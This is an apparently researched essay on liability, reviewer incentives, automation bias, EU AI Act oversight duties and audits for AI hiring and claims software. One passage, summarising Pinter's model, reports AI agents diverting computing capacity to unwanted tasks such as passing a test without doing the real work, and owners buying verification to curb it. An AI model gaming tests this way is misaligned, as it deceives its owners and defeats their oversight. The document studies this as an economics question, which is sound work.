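American negligence law has a rule much like the formula for everyone together. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In January 1944 a tug's crew mishandled the mooring lines of some barges in New York harbour. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

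Judge Learned Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the injury it would then cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L. The court held that the owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours and so could not recover all its losses from the sinking.

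For a deployer, B is the cost of the check and PL becomes *p × m × L*, after allowing for the errors a reviewer would miss. The formula does not include the share of the loss that the deployer bears, so a deployer that skips a $12 check worth $60 to everyone combined would be negligent even if the error cost it nothing. The deployer's optimism is also a weak defence, because the court asks what risk it could reasonably have expected. In the harbour case, the owner should have foreseen that crews in a hurry might be careless with the lines.

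The rule changes a deployer's behaviour only if enough of the people it harms sue and win. In the example, a deployer that checks nothing causes an average loss of $100 per decision. If 10% of victims win full compensation, it expects to pay $10 per decision, less than the $12 check. Under a negligence rule, where a deployer that checks owes nothing even for the errors its reviewer misses, checking breaks even when 12% of victims win. Under strict liability, where the deployer pays for every error however careful it was, checking reduces its expected payments by only 60%, because the reviewer misses the rest of the errors. Checking then breaks even only when 20% of victims win. A negligence rule can therefore encourage checking with fewer lawsuits, as long as courts can tell a real check from a cursory one.

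For many of the people AI judges, the negligence rule is only a benchmark, because negligence law often does not compensate purely financial losses. A rejected applicant would usually have to rely on discrimination or data protection law instead.

The rule is also hard to apply to human oversight when the reviewer cannot judge the output. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of software that detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see. A doctor cannot confirm the result however long she looks, so the burden of checking is in effect infinite. Htin argues that courts should instead ask whether the deployer gave its reviewers a job that people can do, and whether the vendor built a system that people can oversee. The vendor may be able to prevent errors most cheaply, because one improvement to the software benefits every customer.

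Liability insurance creates moral hazard if the premium stays the same however careless the deployer is. In the better case that Htin describes, the insurer lowers the premium for firms that take precautions, so a firm adopts any precaution that costs less than it saves.

Blame can also fall on the reviewer. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber reached a civil settlement with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls a person in the driver's position a "liability sponge". The more blame a company expects its reviewers to absorb, the less it gains by improving the system around them.

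### Whether the vendor or the deployer should pay

The deployer's share also depends on how much of the liability the vendor takes. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) ask whether the operator (the deployer here) or the developer (the vendor) should pay when AI output harms a third party.

The operator chooses between a safe option, which earns nothing and harms nobody, and a risky one, which earns a profit but may cause someone else a larger loss. In the revised version, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) give the example of a lawyer who can settle a client's case or take it to trial. An AI system recommends one of the options. Its recommendation is correct when its information is sound, but no better than a coin toss when it is hallucinating.

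The operator can pay to check the output. The check exposes some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm. An operator that finds a hallucination relies on what it knew before. If harm occurs, the operator's reputation suffers no matter who pays the compensation. The developer can spend money to make the system hallucinate less often, but buyers cannot see how much it has spent.

If the operator is liable for all the harm (a borne share of 100%), it checks exactly when checking is worthwhile for everyone. Putting the illustrative values from one of the paper's graphs into its formulas gives three ranges. The operator ignores the AI if the AI is sound less than about 14% of the time. Between 14% and 89%, it uses the AI and checks any recommendation to take the risky option. Above 89%, it follows the AI without checking, because hallucinations are too rare to justify the cost of checking.

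If the developer is liable, the operator risks only its reputation. With these values, that risk is too small to outweigh the profit, so the operator never checks. If the two split the liability and the AI is sound 80% of the time, the operator checks only if it bears at least 74% of the harm. The simple formula gives a share of only about half, since a check is worth nearly twice its cost to everyone together. The operator needs the larger share because, as in Obidzinski and Oytana's formula, it gives up the profit from going ahead when a check stops it.

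The advantage of developer liability is that it gives the developer a reason to invest in accuracy. Buyers cannot see how much the developer has invested, so it cannot charge them more for the investment, and only the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to invest. Once the technology is so accurate that nobody would check it under either rule, only developer liability has any effect, because it still leads the developer to improve the software. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only while checking is still valuable, and that the best rule may change as AI improves. If buyers could observe accuracy, operator liability would produce both the right investment and the right amount of checking.

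These results assume that whoever is liable can pay and that victims receive full compensation. Carol's situation is closer to the model's case without any liability, in which the operator checks only to protect its reputation and the developer invests nothing beyond the existing technology. Operators in this model also understand on average how accurate the AI is, contrary to premise 2.

Obidzinski and Oytana drop that last assumption and reach a different recommendation. If an overconfident user bears all the liability, the vendor can sell her a worse product, because she does not fully notice the difference. If the vendor bears it all, she stops making any effort. When her effort is worthwhile, the best split leaves her just enough liability to keep her careful and gives the vendor the rest. A negligence rule that sets a minimum quality for the algorithm would generally work better, but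 a court would have to know the right minimum and whether the vendor had met it.

Contracts can move the liability again. De Chiara and colleagues mention that Microsoft promised to protect paying customers whom copyright holders sue over material its AI produced. Such a promise, called an indemnity, makes customers more willing to buy and may commit the vendor to improving its product, but it also gives customers less reason to check. Suppose a deployer bears 30% of the loss from an error, including 20 percentage points of legal liability. If the vendor takes over those 20 points, the value of the check to the deployer falls from $18 to $6 and the deployer stops checking. Other vendors shift risk to users instead, using disclaimers to tell them to verify the output themselves.

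Neither kind of clause helps the applicant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that contracts divide losses between deployers and providers but give nothing to the person harmed. It also warns, drawing on the economics of accident law, that if several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the loss will do too little to prevent it. That is a reason to leave both the vendor and the deployer bearing some of the loss, although courts have not yet settled how far vendors of hiring software are liable for rejections.

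### How better software can do more harm

Better software can lead a deployer to stop checks that are still worthwhile overall. In a version of the earlier example where the deployer bears 25% of the loss and knows the error rate exactly, a check is worth $15 to the deployer at an error rate of 5%, so it pays the $12 cost. If an update cuts the error rate to 3%, a check is worth only $9 to the deployer, so it stops checking, although each check would still be worth $36 to everyone combined.

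| Per 1,000 decisions | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the software makes | 50 | 30 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 30 | 0 |
| Errors that reach people | 20 | 30 |
| Cost of checking | $12,000 | $0 |
| Loss from errors | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Deployer's total cost | $22,000 | $15,000 |
| Everyone's total cost | $52,000 | $60,000 |

The software makes 40% fewer errors, but 50% more errors reach people. The deployer saves $7,000, while everybody else loses $15,000. A bigger improvement, to an error rate below 2%, would have avoided the problem because fewer than 20 errors would get through even without checks.

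De Chiara and colleagues find the same kind of effect in their model when the developer is liable and the operator checks to protect its reputation. A small rise in accuracy can lead the operator to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. They also find that if operators get better at catching hallucinations, the developer may invest too little in accuracy, because it expects to pay for fewer errors.

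### Enough checking, or too much

Firms have their own reasons to check decisions when an error, such as a bad hire or a wrongly paid claim, costs them a lot. The formula also understates the value of a check that reveals a recurring fault. Suppose a deployer that bears 10% of the cost of errors spends $1,200 checking 100 rejections and discovers that the software misreads every two-column CV. If that fault would have caused 500 more errors at $2,000 each, finding it saves the deployer $100,000. The check is then worth paying for even if the chance of finding such a fault is only slightly above 1.2%.

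Occasional sampling can therefore pay where routine checking doesn't, which is the most serious weakness in the argument from low borne shares. Overconfidence also matters more, because a manager who feels sure that the software has no such fault will not spend the $1,200. Better information might change her mind without any new law. But sampling pays only if the fault costs the deployer something, so an insurer that profits from wrongful refusals gains nothing by discovering 500 of them.

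Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, raises a different objection, that firms left to themselves may buy too much verification rather than too little. In this Bank for International Settlements model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks the owners did not want, such as passing a test without doing the real work. Owners can pay for verification that makes diversion less rewarding. Each owner assumes wages will stay the same when deciding how much to buy. But when all firms verify more, they produce more and compete for the same workers, so wages rise and each firm gains less than it expected. If diversion creates no wider danger, the owners therefore buy too much verification.

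The result changes if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy. Verification then has benefits that individual owners ignore, and they may buy too much or too little, depending on whether those benefits outweigh the effect on wages. In either case, moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification makes people better off. Pinter's owners also differ from the deployers in premise 3 because diverted capacity reduces their own output, which gives them a direct reason to prevent it. The model is a good reason not to assume that every market undersupplies checking, but it does not cover a firm whose errors fall mainly on applicants or policyholders.

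Requiring more checks can also waste money. If the software in the first example were wrong only 0.5% of the time, a $12 check would be worth $6 to everyone combined, and customers would probably bear the difference through higher prices or longer waits. The formula also leaves out the harm done when reviewers overturn correct decisions, which is a real risk where the software is more accurate than they are, as the equation was in the puzzle experiment.

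Rules that reward operators just for checking create another kind of waste. De Chiara and colleagues consider a law that makes the developer liable if the operator has checked, and the operator liable if it hasn't. Operators then check more than is worthwhile. If a court can verify that the operator checked but not what it found, and the operator's reputation is not much at risk, the operator may check only to shift liability to the developer, and then take the risky option even when the check has exposed a hallucination.

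The value of a check also depends on how carefully the reviewer does it. If the reviewer in the first example caught 10% of the errors instead of 60%, the check would still cost $12 but would be worth only $10, so it would lose money even for a deployer that bore the whole loss.

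## Why human reviewers stop looking for errors

A deployer that decides to pay for checks still has to get somebody to carry them out. The garden-centre chain could order its recruiter to read every red application before rejecting it. But if she opened each CV for two seconds and clicked "confirm", her manager would see the same list of completed reviews as if she had read every line.

A recruiter might stop looking for the software's errors for either of two reasons. Automation bias is a habit of deferring to a machine's output, even when there is good reason to doubt it. Rational neglect is a choice not to check, because checking takes effort and rarely turns up an error. A recruiter with automation bias overrates the software, while one who rationally neglects her checks may know its error rate exactly. Training might cure automation bias, but it won't persuade a recruiter to make checks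 that she has correctly judged to be a poor use of her time.

### Habit and calculation

Even experts can show automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. But people do not always defer. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of several hundred radiologists, some of whom had an AI diagnostic tool. The tool alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet radiologists who had it did no better on average than those without it. They gave its predictions too little weight, and they overlooked that it often used the same information they did, which made its agreement weaker evidence than they thought.

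Rational neglect requires no misjudgement at all. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a person who knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are will still follow the AI whenever

*AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − cost of effort ÷ (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)*

Suppose the recruiter would be right about 90% of applicants if she read their CVs closely, and the software is right about 85%. She values the effort of reading each CV closely at 50p. If the difference between a right and a wrong decision is worth £5 to her, she will follow any software that is right at least 80% of the time, so she does not read closely. If the difference is worth £20, the threshold rises to 87.5%, so she does. The applicants may have thousands of pounds at stake, but their losses influence her choice only to the extent that they have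 consequences for her.

A reviewer's effort may also stop suddenly. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. In the model, a tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can change which option she chooses, so a manager who expects standards to slip gradually may get no warning. The model also shows that workers who are good at checking become more valuable to their employer when they get the AI, while some weaker checkers become less valuable because they delegate too much.

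### Why better software makes checking more expensive

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that organisations mostly use AI where it performs well, which makes its errors hard to detect. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, studied how this affects reviewers' pay. As the software improves, a firm has to pay more and more to keep reviewers alert, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational firm may respond by delaying better AI, by removing human reviewers and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing less reliable software that keeps its staff engaged.

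The reason is that effort changes the outcome only when the software is wrong. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set this out in a general model. The employer cannot see how hard the reviewer is trying, so it pays her for correct results. If the software is wrong with probability *p* and a careful reviewer corrects a fraction *q* of its errors, her effort raises the chance of a correct result by *p × q*. With a bonus *R* for each correct decision and an effort cost *c*, she checks only if

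*p × q × R ≥ c*, which means *R ≥ c ÷ (p × q)*

Suppose careful checking costs the reviewer effort worth $1.20 per decision and catches 60% of errors.

| Software's error rate | Extra chance of a correct result if she checks | Bonus needed per correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 points | $20 |
| 5% | 3 points | $40 |
| 1% | 0.6 points | $200 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the necessary bonus rises tenfold, although the reviewer's work is no harder. Nearly all the money goes to decisions that would have been correct anyway. At a 1% error rate, the employer would pay about $199,000 per 1,000 decisions to catch six errors, or roughly $33,000 each.

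Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct decisions and the reviewer is risk-neutral (she values a gamble at its average payout), the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate. Other rules based only on accuracy, such as a prize for high accuracy over a whole batch, might slow the increase, but under any such rule the minimum payment for a risk-neutral reviewer still grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*. That lower limit doubles as the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and it grows faster for reviewers who dislike risk.

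These results assume that pay can never fall below zero. If the employer in the example could fine the reviewer $200 for each error she missed, the threat would motivate her just as well, and about $2 of basic pay per decision would cover her effort and her average fines. Few employers can fine their staff like this, but the threat of dismissal works in a similar way, except that the reviewer can lose no more than the job is worth to her. The model also leaves out conscientious people who would check without being paid to.

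A harder problem for employers is knowing which hiring decisions were correct. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for planning human oversight, uses the example of software that scores video interviews. The main risk it identifies is that applicants get lower scores than they deserve, but the outcomes it lists are time to hire and the later performance of the people hired. Neither would show that a reviewer had saved a good applicant from rejection. A recruiter whose bonus depended on those outcomes would do best to confirm rejections quickly.

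### Paying reviewers to find planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a way around the paradox. The employer plants errors in a small share of cases and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. She cannot tell which cases have planted errors without checking, so she has to check them all. Airports do something similar when they add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of passengers' bags.

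If the employer in the earlier example plants errors in 5% of cases, a bonus of $40 for each one corrected is enough to cover the reviewer's effort. Checking a case then earns her an average of 5% × 60% × $40, or $1.20. The bonuses cost the employer the same $1.20 per case even if the software itself makes almost no errors. Yin and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated reviewers who label data. Combined with a better choice of which cases to label, it cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 70% to 80% in those simulations.

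Planted errors are harder to use when the cases concern real people. If the garden-centre chain changes a good applicant's score from green to red as a test and the recruiter misses it, somebody has to restore the score before the rejection email goes out. Invented applicants avoid that danger, but reviewing them takes time that recruiters need for real ones. Planted errors are even harder to use in employee monitoring, because a false alert about a real employee may lead her manager to question her about something the company knows she did not do. Inventing an employee is unlikely to work either, since a manager with a team of twelve would know that the person was not on it.

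The employer also needs errors that resemble the software's real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering correct outputs or reusing corrected past mistakes. An insurer can reuse the denials it has reversed, but an employer has discovered very few of its false rejections. It can plant a misread date, because the CV shows the right one, but not a wrong choice between two good payroll clerks, because it doesn't know which choice was right. Reviewers might become excellent at finding clerical errors and pay less attention to everything else.

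### Experiments with recruiters and résumés

An older experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether better software makes recruiters careless. It used prediction algorithms rather than language models. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. The applications came from an international skills survey that had measured mathematical ability, and the recruiters had to decide whom to interview on that ability alone. They earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI advice or advice that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them which.

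| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI followed it more often than those with the weaker one and spent about 11 seconds less on each application. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made people look harder, rather than the better one making them less attentive.

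The extra effort achieved little, as the difference between 75% and 74% correct could easily be chance. On a second measure, which also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI did better, but the result was borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have scored 85% by accepting all its recommendations. Overruling it therefore lowered their overall score. Collins also notes that the instructions described the better software more favourably, as making "a few" mistakes instead of "some", which may have influenced how closely people checked.

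Following the software does more damage when it is biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people recruited online four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to choose more people from one group than the other. For some choices, participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI whose racial bias the experimenters controlled.

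For well-paid jobs, participants without AI favoured the White candidates 49% of the time. The figure was 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, based on tests of real language models, it favoured White candidates 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. Hiring experience made no measurable difference.

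Some of this looks like automation bias. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor became about 45 points less likely to favour White candidates. But rational neglect could also explain much of the result. The candidates were equally good, participants' pay did not depend on their choices, and following the AI was an easy way to break a tie. Each choice was defensible by itself, and the bias appeared only across hundreds of them. A recruiter who fills one post at a time could follow a biased system for years without noticing the bias.

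### When review helps

Holstein and colleagues tested whether better incentives could make people more selective about when to trust an AI. They asked 180 people to classify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. For each image, participants could see how confident the AI was and either accept its answer or work it out themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had solved the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus a bonus of 6 pence for solving an image themselves only when the AI's confidence was low.

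| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by one point, but by more than seven points on the images where human effort was most useful. The flat bonus made results slightly worse. Participants offered it often chose to solve an image and then submitted the AI's answer, and some admitted doing so for the money. An employer that rewards recruiters for writing their own comment on each application might likewise get many comments that repeat the software's score.

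Targeting works only if the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Wharton reports a similar proposal from Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology study, to automate the decisions an AI is confident about and leave the harder ones to people. But the garden-centre chain's software may have been confident that Carol left her job in 2019. If so, a system that sent the recruiter only doubtful cases would have rejected her without anyone seeing her CV, so the chain would still need to check some confident decisions at random.

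Making checks easier is probably more reliable than raising pay. If the screen showed the original CV next to the employment dates the software extracted, the recruiter could spot Carol's missing years in a few seconds. In the earlier pay example, cutting the effort of a check from $1.20 to 12 cents would reduce the bonus needed at a 1% error rate from $200 to $20, the same bonus the employer needed at a 10% error rate before the cut.

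### How a manager's confidence reaches the reviewer

A manager who trusts the software can pass that trust on without mentioning it. If he expects the recruiter to finish 340 applications in a seven-hour day, she has 74 seconds for each. Nicolas Spatola argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that governments should not assume a human reviewer keeps an automated system accountable. A FedScoop commentary describes how a reviewer can meet a requirement for human oversight on paper without the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system.

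A reviewer may also check less if the manager understates the error rate. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model check figures in AI-written business briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When the prompt gave a tenth of that rate, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a typical brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This is not direct evidence about people, but it shows how a false belief can reduce checking with no change in ability or pay.

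The manager may even see the lost checks as an improvement, because the time saved appears on the worker's timesheet while the later repairs may appear on somebody else's. In an example from Lijo's mathematical model, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten hours to fix later if nobody finds it. A worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per document, but the errors she misses leave everyone 33.5 minutes worse off overall.

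A limit on overrides can make a manager's overconfidence in the software seem justified. Suppose he believes the software is wrong 2% of the time and tells reviewers to overrule no more than 2% of its decisions, but it is actually wrong 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 decisions, a careful reviewer would find 30 of the 50 errors, but she is allowed to correct only 20. She can knowingly let ten errors through or stop looking once she has reached her limit. The manager then sees an override rate of 2% and concludes that he was right about the software.

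Discipline has a similar effect if it falls mainly on people who disagree with the system. A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth alleges that this happened there. A recruiter might be blamed for every mistaken override but for only one in ten of the errors she lets through, because the rest are never discovered. If the blame is equally unpleasant each time, she is better off overruling the software only when she is more than about 91% sure that it is wrong, so if she is 80% sure that Carol's dates are wrong, she is better off saying nothing.

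### Laws that require human oversight

Many laws nevertheless rely on reviewers to catch errors. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirement for human review. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including software for recruiting, monitoring and evaluating workers. The high-risk list also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but it does not mention private insurers' decisions on claims or ordinary customer-service chatbots.

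Article 14 requires vendors, which the Act calls providers, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override it or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

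Neither duty applies yet to hiring or workplace software. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

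Article 14 names automation bias, but knowing about the bias will not help a reviewer who has worked out that checking is not worth her while. Article 26 comes closer to addressing this problem, because "support" could include enough time to check and protection from punishment for overruling the software. But it sets neither a minimum time nor the share of errors a reviewer should catch. An employer could train its recruiters, give them formal authority to overrule the software and still expect them to review 340 applications a day.

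*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of AI agents conducted for the research institute Data & Society, gives a more practical test. An overseer needs to know the system's weaknesses, see what it is doing, control it and step in before harm occurs. The garden-centre chain's recruiter could overrule the software and had until the next morning to do so. But she saw only a red label and did not know that the software misread two-column CVs, so she would have struggled to catch the error even if her job had depended on it.

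Green (2022) objects to the whole approach. His survey of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight required of them. It also found that the policies make matters worse by creating a false sense of security about faulty systems and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval.

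Applicants' preferences give some support to the worry about false security. Job seekers favour hiring systems that involve a human, so a company could win their goodwill by employing someone who confirms every score. Wang and colleagues also found that job seekers preferred a human who decides after getting the AI's suggestion to one who sees only the applicants left after AI screening. A recruiter who just glances at the red list appears to give applicants the arrangement they prefer.

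The best reply to Green is that his evidence counts against human review of software under bad conditions, and conditions can change. Michigan's unemployment agency, for instance, reversed most of the automated fraud findings it reviewed. Participants in Holstein and colleagues' study corrected more errors when the rewards steered them to the right cases. There also has to be someone who can listen to an explanation that is not in the data. If the law stopped requiring a human, Carol could phone the chain about her dates and find nobody with the authority to change them.

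This reply does not refute Green's demand for evidence, which would improve the existing rules. His call for democratic approval suits a government agency better than a private employer such as a chain of garden centres, but a regulator could ask such an employer how many planted errors its recruiters catch at their normal working speed. Articles 14 and 26 do not require employers to measure this.

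## Why deployers avoid audits, and what audit laws have changed

An employer could find out how often its software makes mistakes, and how many of them its recruiters catch, even if no law requires it. An audit might have found the fault that lost Carol her chance at the job, because software that misreads her two-column CV will probably misread hundreds of others. But many deployers see good reasons to avoid an audit.

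### Who can run an audit

An auditor could test whether high-scoring applicants do well in the job, whether a CV gets the same score when the software reads it twice, or whether recruiters notice planted errors. The audits that New York City requires of employers cover only whether hiring software favours one sex or race over another.

A deployer can audit its own software, since it holds the applications and could interview some of the people the software rejected, but outsiders have little reason to believe a company that audits itself. A paid auditor is more credible, although the company usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Regulators don't depend on that fee, but they may lack technical staff or the power to demand records. Researchers can test some systems without anyone's permission, as Gao and colleagues did when they gave language models pairs of applicants with different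 names, but they cannot see an employer's settings or its real applicants.

Paid auditors may not see much of the system either. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's audit law, explains that most employers lease their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's model and training data. The city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

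### The impact ratio and what it misses

Hiring audits usually measure bias with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 20 of 100 women, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb from American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants a closer look, but does not prove discrimination. If the tool had advanced four more women, the ratio would have been 0.8.

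With so few applicants, luck could explain the difference. Even if the tool treated men and women identically, a gap of ten points or more would turn up in about one audit in 15. At a large employer with 20,000 applicants, chance would almost never produce a ratio of 0.85, yet that ratio passes the guideline. The ratio also stays high when a tool advances nearly everybody. If 96% of men and 90% of women pass, the ratio is 0.94, although the tool rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

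A bigger weakness is that the ratio ignores whether the applicants were suitable. If the 60 men and 20 women were the only suitable people who applied, a tool that selected exactly those people would have a ratio of 0.67, while one that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.0.

### What an audit is worth to the deployer

Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and has a 20% chance of finding serious bias. Fixing the bias would save the deployer $150,000 in legal claims and bad hiring decisions, after the cost of the repair. But the report might become evidence in a lawsuit over past rejections, which adds $100,000 to the deployer's expected legal costs. A clean report is worth only $5,000 in goodwill, because people who distrust the company may also distrust an auditor it pays.

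If the report stays out of court, the audit is worth 20% × $150,000 + 80% × $5,000 − $20,000, or $14,000. The other values are calculated the same way.

| | Deployer knows the chance of bias is 20% | Deployer believes it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A bad report stays out of court | $14,000 | −$7,750 |
| A bad report may become evidence | −$6,000 | −$12,750 |

The deployer gains financially from the audit only if it is realistic about its software and can keep a bad report private. The legal risk lowers the audit's value by $20,000 for the realistic deployer but by only $5,000 for the overconfident one. This risk therefore most discourages companies that suspect a problem, which have the most reason to look for one.

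Lawyers can reduce the risk. In *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having their existing bias audits reviewed under legal privilege, which may protect the review from disclosure in court. The company can then learn about problems in private, but a review that nobody else sees cannot reassure applicants.

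Some companies still have good reasons to audit, such as preparing a defence in court. Connecticut's new AI law does not require bias audits, but it allows courts and the state's human rights commission to consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). If this evidence halved the $100,000 of extra legal costs, the audit would be worth $4,000 to the realistic deployer, but the overconfident one would still expect to lose about $10,000. The court or commission may also give the evidence no weight, as Mills (2026) points out in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

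Buyers can also demand audits. A vendor that serves hundreds of employers can spread the cost among them, and a clean report may help it win customers. *Null Compliance* found 19 audit reports within a month of New York City's law taking effect, including five from vendors that the law does not cover.

An audit can also help an employer make better decisions by finding a recurring fault, such as the misreading of two-column CVs. A bias audit will find such a fault only if it affects one group more than another, so an employer that wants better hires needs a broader test.

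### Deployers as agents of the public

When deployers decide whether an audit is worthwhile, they don't count its value to everyone else. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that vendors and deployers should not be free to decide how much to reveal, because they act partly as agents of the public. Anti-discrimination law, for example, gives employers a duty to carry out on the public's behalf. The employer controls how well it carries out that duty, while the public sees only the results.

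Bad decisions are arguably more than an externality, because rejected applicants cannot see how an employer chose its software or what it gave up to save money, whereas a factory's neighbours can often see the smoke. An employer can put too little effort into accuracy without anyone noticing. It can also work hard on the errors that people will blame it for, such as bad hires, and neglect the rest.

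Automation does not remove these temptations, but shifts them to when someone designs or buys the system. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of Amazon, which trained a CV-screening tool on its own hiring history and found that the tool disadvantaged women. A single decision about training data reproduced a bias that had previously come from many separate human decisions.

Companies often defend secrecy by saying that applicants would game a system they understood. Cofone and Strandburg think this is a serious risk only when the system measures something loosely related to what the employer wants, the disclosure covers something applicants can easily change, and changing it doesn't make them better suited to the job.

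Suppose a charity wants staff who are devoted to community service. It could look for people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, or for people who have volunteered for ten hours once. Few people would do 2,600 hours of unpaid work just to pass a screening tool, but anyone could do ten, which is poor evidence of devotion anyway. The systems that are easiest to game therefore tend to be the ones that most need improving. Some responses to disclosure are also not gaming at all. If Carol learned about the fault and put her CV into one column, she would be correcting the software's mistake.

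The other common defence is that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a vendor may need some protection from copying by competitors. But secrecy encourages useful innovation only if buyers can recognise a good product. They compare decision software to what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality is hard to judge even after using it. Competitors also cannot reverse-engineer the software as they could a new kind of engine, because its outputs are scattered among thousands of applicants, so secrecy may protect a vendor for much longer than the vendor needs to recover its investment.

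### Error profiles as a first step

Neither defence justifies hiding how often a system is wrong. If a company discloses that its software rejects 30% of suitable women, that doesn't show competitors how to build the software or applicants how to fool it. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore start by making companies disclose an error profile, which shows how often a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people in each group.

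In this invented example, the tool advances 30% of men and 30% of women, so its impact ratio is a perfect 1.0.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Advanced | 60 | 30 |
| Suitable but rejected | 6 | 18 |
| Unsuitable but advanced | 6 | 18 |

The tool rejects 10% of the suitable men and 60% of the suitable women, perhaps because most of its training data came from men. The overall error rate of 16% does not show this difference.

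Under the proposal, a system that makes few errors in any group would face little further scrutiny of its design. If it makes many errors, the company would have to justify using it. If it wrongly rejects far more people than it wrongly accepts, the company would have to explain why. An employer with many more good applicants than jobs may have a good reason, since a strict first cut saves time. Large differences in error rates between groups would create a presumption that something is wrong, and a company that could not rebut it would have to reveal more, such as where the training data came from and what the system was designed to predict. Disclosure of the most sensitive details could be limited to an auditor, a regulator or a court.

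One objection is that error profiles would be expensive to produce. Cofone and Strandburg reply that vendors already have test data and are well placed to calculate approximate figures. That answer is fair for a large vendor, but the people in its test data may be quite unlike a particular employer's applicants.

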